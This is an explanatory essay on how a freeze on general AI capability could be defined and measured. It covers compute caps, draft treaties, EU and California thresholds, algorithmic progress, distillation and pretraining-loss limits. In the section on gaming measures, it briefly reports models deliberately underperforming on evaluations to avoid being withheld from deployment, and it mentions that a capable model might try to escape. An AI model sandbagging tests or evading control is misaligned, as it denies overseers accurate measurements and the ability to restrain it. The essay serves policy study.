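# How to Define and Measure the General Capability Level That an AI Freeze Would Hold Fixed

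## What a freeze on general AI capability would have to measure

A capability freeze is a rule that lets AI work continue but forbids models whose general capability exceeds a stated level. General capability here means ability across many unrelated kinds of task, from drafting a contract to finding a bug, as opposed to skill in one domain. Under such a freeze, people could go on using ChatGPT exactly as they do today, as the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2026) points out, and researchers could keep studying the models behind it. But somebody would have to decide whether each new model exceeds the limit, and a developer and an inspector may disagree about whether a model is "too capable". To resolve such disagreements, the rule must specify a quantity that both can measure and a maximum value for it.

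Nobody has yet agreed on how to measure general capability for a freeze. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. It called for a public and verifiable pause but did not define "more powerful". Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) responded to that objection by proposing the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so that a pause could apply above some threshold. It gave no figure, and it also described the demand as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", as if size and power were the same thing. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that OpenAI's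 chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. That same day the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but asked for a slower pace. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would rather block models above certain capability thresholds than cap computing power, but proposes no values for the thresholds.

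### How developers make and run a model

Work on a leading model starts with pretraining. The developer collects a very large body of text and other data and trains a neural network to predict it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the next predictions slightly better. Pretraining is usually the largest stage. Post-training is all later training of the same model. It includes fine-tuning, which continues the process on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to a good score. After training, the weights stay fixed and people run the model, which engineers call inference. They can still vary the instructions, the tools, and how long the model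 may reason in writing before it answers.

A freeze that covers only one stage of a model's development can miss years of progress in another. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes pretraining as the stage that creates the intelligence, while prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning bring out what is already there. But in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi noticed that OpenAI's own pretraining scores barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and concluded that nearly all of the company's progress in between came from post-training and the move to models that reason at length.

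Developers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to find out what a finished model can do. Models learn to score very well on a benchmark soon after it appears, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes, and somebody then writes a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. A high score can also overstate what a model can do. By 2018, language models had passed human performance on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

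Training a frontier model also takes far more hardware than running it, which affects where a freeze can be enforced. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips used for AI), and that a single cluster of only a few can then run it. The weights are a file, so anyone who has them can copy them, and a government that had deleted every copy could hardly prove it to a rival. Barnett concludes that it is far easier never to train a dangerous model than to contain one afterwards.

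### Where the ceiling could go

One argument for freezing capability is that it would give safety researchers more time with current models, which they use for part of their work. If competition doubles the pace of development, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, models at any given level stay in use for half as long before stronger ones replace them, and less safety research gets done at each level. This is a reason to stop or slow down at some level, but it doesn't establish which one.

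A government could set the ceiling at the best existing model and let everyone else catch up to it. This is probably what most people picture. It is demanding because an inspector must determine whether one company's new model is stronger than another company's old one, even though the two companies used different data and methods. The ceiling also depends on whether "existing" includes models that a company has built but not released. For example, OpenAI's published pretraining scores include an internal model well ahead of the best one it sells.

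Freezing each developer at its own level would avoid the need to compare companies. Each firm would only have to show that its next model is no stronger than its last, using whatever measure it already trusts. But the rule would lock in the present ranking, so firms and countries that are behind would have good reason to refuse it. It would also set no level for a newcomer with no earlier model.

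If the ceiling is below today's frontier, some existing models will already exceed it. A government could order developers to destroy those models, though Barnett's point about copies makes this difficult, or it could allow them and restrict only new training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach in a draft treaty that would still let people run today's models.

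Other proposals set the ceiling above any existing model. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) contrasts with Amodei's milder plan. OpenAI wants limits that move as safeguards improve. Such ceilings are hard to test because no model at that level exists. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, evaluators can interact directly with an existing model but can only infer from current models what a future one will do. Scher and colleagues conclude that because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, the limit should be well below the level where they might.

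A freeze can also be set too low, at least if the aim is to use the time for research. The essay *AI for AI safety* describes a possible "sweet spot" in which models are capable enough to speed up safety work radically but not yet capable enough to disempower humanity. A freeze well below that zone would give up much of the help. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the people behind that scheme for an internationally coordinated slowdown, makes a similar case. It estimates a 95% chance of a great future if the world carries out a ten-year version of the plan well, 50% for a ten-year slowdown by blunt compute caps that make no exception for safety research, and 20% for no slowdown. These are only one person's guesses, but most of the gap between 95% and 50% comes from how well the slowdown is run, including whether regulators can tell safety work from work that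 makes models stronger.

### General and narrow capability

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint research agenda for AI safety, separates autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how broad its scope is) and intelligence within a domain, and notes that risk generally rises with each. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that engineers have many tools for limiting each of them in systems with safety-critical jobs. A system can therefore be far better than any human at one thing and have no ability outside it, which is the main reason to aim a freeze at general capability in particular.

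General capability is the more worrying kind because it brings unexpected abilities. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear as OpenAI's pretraining scores improved. A cap on general capability would, if it worked, also hold back abilities nobody foresaw, which a list of forbidden skills would miss.

People would like much AI work to continue during a freeze. Barnett would restrict research that raises general-purpose capability but permit training runs aimed at narrow, safe domains. Scher and colleagues would exempt applications such as self-driving cars. The 2023 letter called for refocusing AI development on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust, rather than halting it in general. Tools for that purpose are especially strong candidates for exemption, such as programs that trace what happens inside a model or prove that software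 does what its designers intended. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, warns that shutting down nearly all AI development can block the alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) that the shutdown was supposed to allow time for.

A narrow model can still be dangerous. In its answers to critics, the Future of Life Institute points out that researchers showed in 2022 that a model meant to generate therapeutic drugs could generate novel biochemical weapons instead. A freeze on general capability would not cover that model, so a different rule would have to.

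### Five demands on a measure

A freeze needs a number that tracks general capability, rising when a model improves across unrelated tasks and barely changing when it improves at only one. Capping a proxy such as computing power would not reliably hold capability fixed. 80,000 Hours compares such a cap to a limit on how much fuel a car may use, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. A more fundamental worry is whether general capability is a single quantity at all, since it would not be if skill at one kind of task did not predict skill at another. Second Thoughts warns that performance on one benchmark is weak evidence of performance on another.

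Regulators also need to know a model's capability level before training ends, and preferably before it begins. Once the weights exist, someone can steal them, and a sufficiently capable model might try to escape. 80,000 Hours raises this objection to safety checkpoints that apply only after a model has shown something dangerous. A measurement halfway through training would be enough if someone can still stop the run.

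A freeze would also need a common scale for comparing developers, unless it held each company at its own level. Pachocki concedes that OpenAI's preferred measure is weak at such comparisons, because companies train on different mixtures of data and test on different datasets.

Outsiders must be able to check the result. 80,000 Hours complains that each company currently sets its own thresholds, evaluates its own models and can change the thresholds whenever it likes. The requirement is stricter between states. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so neither would put much trust in a figure that rested on the other's word.

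Finally, the measure has to be hard to game. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a mandatory risk report that a determined company would find difficult to game, and accuses Anthropic of already keeping one safety document for California's AI law and another "for real". A freeze makes this problem worse because developers, who usually want high benchmark scores, would want low ones when they are close to the ceiling. A developer can easily get a low score by using a clumsy prompt or leaving out the tools. Models may also lower their own scores. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers have caught models doing badly on purpose when the models worked out that a high score would keep them from being deployed.

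It is hard to meet all five at once. A developer can state its planned computing budget before training starts, but the budget is only an input. Testing the finished model comes much closer to measuring what people care about, but by then the weights already exist.

### Three test cases

A measure that seems sensible for ordinary general models can still give wrong results in borderline cases, where most disputes would arise. These cases fall into three types.

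The specialist trained from scratch has seen data from only one domain. For example, a model trained on protein sequences and structures may predict how a new protein will fold far better than any person can, but it cannot answer a question in English. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives two ways to keep a system narrow, training it on a limited dataset for a specific task and distilling a small system from a general one. A cap on general capability should allow the protein model however large it is, because a cap that blocked it would be based on something other than general capability.

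A permitted general model that is trained further on one domain is harder to judge. Suppose a developer takes a model just under the ceiling and puts it through months of reinforcement learning on formal proof, meaning mathematics written in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. The domain suits this kind of training because the checker can grade millions of attempts without a human. Safety researchers might well want to advance it too, because the same skill helps to prove things about software. If the model ends up much better at proofs, the right verdict depends on whether it has also become better at planning, programming or arguing, which is an empirical question. A good measure would rise if those other abilities had improved too, but not if only the proofs had.

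In the last case, a general model gets better tools or more thinking time, but its weights stay the same as when it passed inspection. Users might give it a web browser, a place to run code, and an hour to work on a problem instead of a minute, and it then completes tasks it used to fail. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning drastically increases capabilities and leaves the pretraining score unchanged. Barnett treats longer running as a separate route to capability, one that might force governments to monitor inference as well as training. The model stays legal if the ceiling applies to its weights, but if the ceiling applies to what people can get done with it, the same weights may be legal in one office and illegal in another, depending on the tools and time each provides.

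## Caps on training compute

The simplest limit to set in a capability freeze is on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications or additions. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. Most detailed proposals for halting AI development set a limit in FLOP, and the main AI laws use one too. An inspector can check a developer's figure against the chips, but the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year.

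### Counting the operations

For a typical language model, engineers estimate training compute with a short rule:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each weight once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens therefore needs

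6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training compute is a poor guide to a model's size, because a developer can use the same compute to train a larger model or to train on more data. The European Commission (2025) gives examples of real models in an annex to its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. One with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. Another with six times as many parameters took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP because its developer used less than a tenth as much data.

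The rule works for dense models, which use every weight to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so applying the rule to its full parameter count overestimates the compute. An inspector can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission does this for an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a top speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s, running at half that speed, and gets about 10^23 FLOP. It accepts estimates within 30% of the true value, an error that hardly matters when the proposed limits are a factor of ten apart.

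Agreeing on which operations to include is harder. Chips can hold numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter formats make arithmetic faster and cheaper. The Commission counts every operation equally. *Article II*, part of a treaty text that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counts either the operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower the count by switching to 8 bits.

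Anyone setting a cap on training compute must decide whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data (text that a model writes for another model to learn from). If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. But it leaves out the compute for publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. On a literal reading, a company could lower its count by publishing its synthetic data.

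The European Commission also excludes failed experiments, even when engineers learned from them how to make the final run more efficient. The treaty text is stricter and counts large searches for good training settings as training runs. Both documents include reinforcement learning, but the Commission excludes the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as a reward model that grades the attempts. Two auditors could therefore report quite different totals for the same model if one followed the treaty text and the other followed the Commission's rules.

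### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work with Barnett at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), bases its halt on training compute. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require advance approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. A separate, lower limit would apply to further training of a finished model.

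*Article IV*, from If Anyone Builds It, sets out an approval process for monitored training runs. Before a run starts, the international authority receives all the training code and a FLOP estimate, and its staff get supervised access to the data. If the authority doesn't reply or ask for more time within 30 days, the run may go ahead. The authority can later demand copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities. So even this compute cap relies on some capability testing, at least for runs below the banned compute level.

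A limit of 10^24 FLOP is low by today's standards. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that such a run costs around a million dollars. The limit would prohibit new training runs as large as those for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24.

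MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but shares Barnett's worry that testing a finished model comes too late. A developer can estimate compute before a training run, and outsiders can verify how much is used by monitoring the chips. Runs that use more compute also tend to cost more, so a cap restricts well-funded projects without affecting hobbyists. MIRI says compute tracks capability "reasonably well", and expects it to do so more closely if governments also restrict research on algorithms.

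Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, as MIRI admits. Scaling laws predict a large training run's performance from smaller runs, but they hold only while the training method and the quality of the data stay the same, and both are improving fast. MIRI chose a low cap because of this uncertainty and because frontier models already seem close to some dangerous abilities. Companies have begun to say, for example, that they can't rule out their models giving novices serious help with biological weapons.

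MIRI admits that its 10^24 cap is a gamble. It is betting that nobody can build superintelligence with that much compute and the methods available when the agreement starts, and that secret research won't make it possible with 10^22, the level at which monitoring begins. MIRI aims to prevent superintelligence, which is a looser goal than holding AI at its present level, and it sets the cap below the frontier only as a margin of safety. It notes that somebody worried about job losses might want a cap so low that no new model ever beats an old one. A capability freeze at today's level has to meet that stricter standard.

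### Other proposals and current law

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only four of which give a FLOP limit. These are the MIRI draft and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The loosest limit is a thousand times the strictest. At MIRI's price of a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, the largest permitted training run would cost a million dollars under the strictest limit and a billion under the loosest.

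| Rule | Line in FLOP | Above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban; monitoring from 10^22 |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | Ban |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | Ban; licence from 10^25 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | Ban; licence from 10^25 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Safety duties |
| California's frontier AI law | 10^26 | Transparency duties |

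The laws in the last two rows regulate models above their thresholds but don't ban them. In the EU, a model above 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high-impact capabilities" unless its provider can show otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the same notice that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also impose these duties on a model below the threshold that proves just as capable. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of models above 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents.

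The EU's experience suggests that such a threshold is hard to keep current. The EU has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated that October, but the threshold dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold as technology advances, and experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, but it had made no commitment. Under a freeze, the same delay would let capability rise, whereas in the EU it only means more paperwork for more companies.

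### What a fixed number lets through

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a developer needs only 1/27 as much after three years. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the developer could then legally train a model as capable as one that would have needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP when the cap was set.

More generally, if the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a cap of T will after t years permit capabilities that would have required T × r^t on the first day. Researchers call this product effective compute. To hold capability fixed, a regulator would have to divide the cap by r every year. At r = 3, a cap of 10^24 would have to fall to 10^22 in a little over four years, and at r = 20 in about eighteen months.

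The number of chips needed to train a given model also falls. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart calculate that, at the threefold rate, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. Chips also provide about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year. This doesn't change how much computing a FLOP limit allows, but it lets more people afford a training run, whether permitted or illegal.

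### How fast the requirement falls

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a formula to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, linking each model's pretraining performance to its size, data and date. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. Their formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which is false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by a member of that team, acknowledges that correcting for this might make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

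Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures capability with one index fitted to many benchmarks, and models it as

capability = k × log(compute) + b.

The number k measures how much capability rises when a developer scales up training compute without changing its methods, and b measures the quality of those methods. Once k is known, any improvement from an old model to a new one that scaling doesn't explain is attributed to b. This approach estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year. But k was estimated from only 12 models in Meta's Llama families, and the range for the yearly fall is twofold to fiftyfold.

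The researchers also used a more direct method, looking for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. Their central estimate was that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 400. A single unusual pair of models can badly distort this kind of estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold fall in one month, or more than 200-million-fold a year.

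*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) relies mainly on the direct method. For each level on a public capability index, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The slopes for individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold and a weighted average close to 60-fold. As a check, he compared two Alibaba models. Seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with about a tenth of the compute. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated a rate of about 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between twofold and 200-fold.

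Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, had produced the steep slopes. Scher removed two of them and still got 16-fold for the median and 44-fold for the average, and Shah withdrew that objection. Other objections remain: newer developers train harder for the benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, which the training count leaves out. Shah nevertheless agreed that threefold was too low. For one capability level, he forecast a fall of about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, compared with Scher's 20-fold.

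| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | What 10^24 FLOP buys after three years, in FLOP at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 10^27 |
| Scher | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 8 × 10^27 |

These researchers were partly measuring different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at pretraining, while the later estimates include some of the gains from post-training. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly others can match a capability someone has already reached. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the goal is possible and can train on the leader's output. Catch-up is the relevant rate for a ceiling below today's best models, as in the MIRI draft, while a ceiling above them depends on frontier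 progress. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires estimating how an old method would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave it.

Estimates of algorithmic progress can appear to agree even when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, cites three sources that all give halving times of six to eight months. One is Epoch AI's figure for training compute and another is a guess by Amodei. The third, by Gundlach and colleagues, is based on falling prices for running models rather than the cost of training them.

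### Whether a cap would slow progress by itself

All these rates come from a period when developers were scaling up as fast as they could. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured progress depended on that growth. They trained small models with and without the best-known inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions individually saved less than half the compute. Together, the inventions gave a 7.9-fold saving, compared with the 21.7-fold saving predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

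The exception was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, from an older one called the LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. If its advantage kept growing with scale at this rate, it would give a 352-fold saving at about 10^22 FLOP, the size of a large training run in 2023. Another 3.7-fold saving came from the Chinchilla rule, which says that developers should use smaller models and more data for the same amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total saving of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. In a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP, the same inventions save perhaps 20-fold.

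This would be good news for a compute cap. Dividing 3,360 by 352 leaves a gain of only about tenfold from everything discovered between the transformer in 2017 and 2023, or roughly 1.5-fold a year at a fixed scale. If that rate continued, a 10^24 run after three years would only match a run of about 3 × 10^24 at the start. Gundlach and colleagues add that some inventions look unimpressive until tried at large scale, so researchers under a cap might never notice them. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow progress in algorithms.

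I̶t would be unwise to rest a treaty on this.

The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not cover better data or the reinforcement learning of recent years. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

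*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. Under a lasting limit, they would have good reason to look for methods that make the most of small ones, as university laboratories already do. No leading developer has yet worked under a long-term cap, so the historical record can't settle whether this is right. A cautious regulator would treat 1.5-fold as an optimistic case.

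### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student needs much less training because it gets worked answers instead of raw text. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI.

When a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs, a compute cap usually doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher. The European Commission explicitly excludes it from the student's total. Even if a regulator counts the compute the teacher uses to generate the training text, this adds little. At two operations per weight per token, a 70-billion-parameter teacher needs about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP to write 100 billion tokens, which is just over 1% of MIRI's limit.

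How much distillation matters depends on where the ceiling is. It mostly spreads existing abilities, and Epoch AI notes that it gives no access to capabilities beyond those of the best model anyone has trained. Under a ceiling at today's frontier, distillation would help developers who are behind catch up without advancing the frontier. The MIRI draft, however, sets its ceiling at 10^24 FLOP and lets everyone keep using old models that took far more. New models distilled from those might be well beyond what the ceiling was supposed to allow.

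A regulator could add the teacher's training compute to the student's, but then almost any student of a frontier model would exceed the limit, even a small one that can only sort customer emails. The rule would also be hard to enforce. Scher observes that public information often doesn't reveal whether a model was distilled, so inspectors would need to see the training data and know where it came from.

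### The critics and the proposed repairs

Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which skills will appear at which scale. Plenty of evidence supports the first point. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, and does far better on a broad test of exam questions.

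In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a more limited use of compute, as an easy and early way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Regulators should then use other evidence to decide what a developer must do. The EU's rules roughly follow this pattern. A provider can object if its harmless model exceeds the threshold, and the Commission can still apply the rules to a dangerous model that falls below it. A hard cap has no second stage, so any model it misclassifies is wrongly banned or wrongly permitted. For a freeze, this seems the strongest reason not to use compute alone.

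To stop AI methods from improving, Scher and colleagues at MIRI would ban research that makes general models more capable, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If the ban worked, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would keep producing roughly the same capability. But the freeze would then depend heavily on the research ban, which inspectors can't verify by counting operations.

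In the monitored band between 10^22 and 10^24, inspectors would also enforce a whitelist. Developers could use algorithms that existed before the agreement, and using a new one would be evidence of illegal research. A list of algorithms is not enough if most recent progress came from better data, as Epoch AI suspects. The treaty's definition of restricted methods does include data selection and data generation, but someone would have to decide whether a new collection of textbooks is ordinary new data or a forbidden improvement, and nobody would monitor training below 10^22.

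The remaining fix is to lower the threshold over time, which the MIRI draft allows. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that a threshold has to fall to keep covering the same capabilities, but find that hidden facilities then become the weak point. Satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 H100 chips, but a hundred fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. At half their rated speed, those hundred chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight months, so the threshold is already low enough to be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues warn that if it kept falling, ordinary home computers would eventually matter, and they don't want anyone to monitor those.

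A fixed schedule of reductions would also fail if progress came in jumps. Scher and colleagues estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed for a given capability 7.2-fold, which is about two years of average progress at once. Gundlach and colleagues put the reduction at about 77-fold for the largest training runs of 2017. If a regulator had been dividing the cap by three each year, the cap would have been far too high by the following spring, and the regulator might not have known.

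### The three test cases

A cap on training compute judges a specialist model trained from scratch by how much compute it took, regardless of how general its abilities are. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, a 2024 protein model, took just over 10^24 FLOP. It can't write an email or plan a project, but the MIRI draft would ban a new model like it unless the authority granted an exemption. A smaller specialist would be allowed, but only because its training used less compute. The European Commission reduces this problem by also considering what a model can generate. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took over 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video, so a pure protein model would not qualify.

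When a developer trains a permitted general model further on one domain, a compute cap is more likely to miss a gain in general capability than to raise a false alarm. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP by the rule above, or 0.04% of a 10^24 FLOP pretraining run, which is too little to trigger any proposed cap. Yet some post-training techniques improve performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30 would, according to estimates that Epoch AI collected. The compute count would also be the same whether the extra training improved only formal proofs or made the model better at planning and programming too. Conversely, a very long run of reinforcement learning on proofs could exceed a compute cap without changing any other ability.

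For an unchanged general model with better tools or more thinking time, the training count stays exactly the same, so the model remains legal.

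## Caps on pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has never seen after the first stage of training, so a cap on it limits a result of training rather than the computing power used. AI companies used to keep this number secret. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models from GPT-3.5 onward and proposed that the industry use them to set common limits. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gave Anthropic's figures and argued against relying on loss alone. With both sets of figures, anyone can check which past models a loss cap would have stopped.

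### How the score is calculated

A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token at that point. Researchers call this average the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

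Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, which add up to 2.303. Dividing by three gives a loss of 0.768 and a perplexity of 2.15. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

The formula's weak point is N, the number of tokens, because each developer splits text into tokens with its own program, called a tokenizer. Suppose another company's tokenizer splits the same text into four tokens, and its model gives the whole text the same probability as the first model did (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1). Its loss is 2.303 divided by four, or 0.576, and its perplexity is 1.78, so it looks much better than the first model even though both predict the text equally well.

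*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by converting one model's perplexity to the other's token count. Here that means raising 1.78 to the power of 4/3, which gives 2.15 again. Bits per byte is a simpler fix, because it replaces the number of tokens with the length of the file:

bits per byte = total negative log-probability ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

If the text is 12 bytes long, both models score 0.277 bits per byte. A developer can't change the number of bytes in a text by choosing a different tokenizer. But the scores still aren't comparable if two companies test on different texts, since routine code is much easier to predict than poetry.

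### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports scores on the company's own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI holds out of training. Pachocki chose code because OpenAI relies most on the code score when judging its own progress.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning, which led OpenAI to develop its reasoning models. Below 0.8, new abilities appeared in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year before one, at about 0.76, began to solve them one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI is already close to that range. According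 to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761 and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732. Another drop of the same size would reach 0.703.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, using perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within it until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow. He doesn't give a number for the first one. A capability freeze would keep the limit without promising to raise it, and would face the same measurement problems.

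Altman and Brockman supported the idea in their 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. In their view, the test for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They also propose limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as human capabilities grow. Loss is an awkward measure for setting these limits because language models are already far better than people at predicting the next token.

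Companies' data and test texts differ, and the score leaves out progress after pretraining. Pachocki admits two other weaknesses. Next-token prediction matters only because new abilities tend to appear as it improves. Also, nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, since some of what programmers write is unpredictable.

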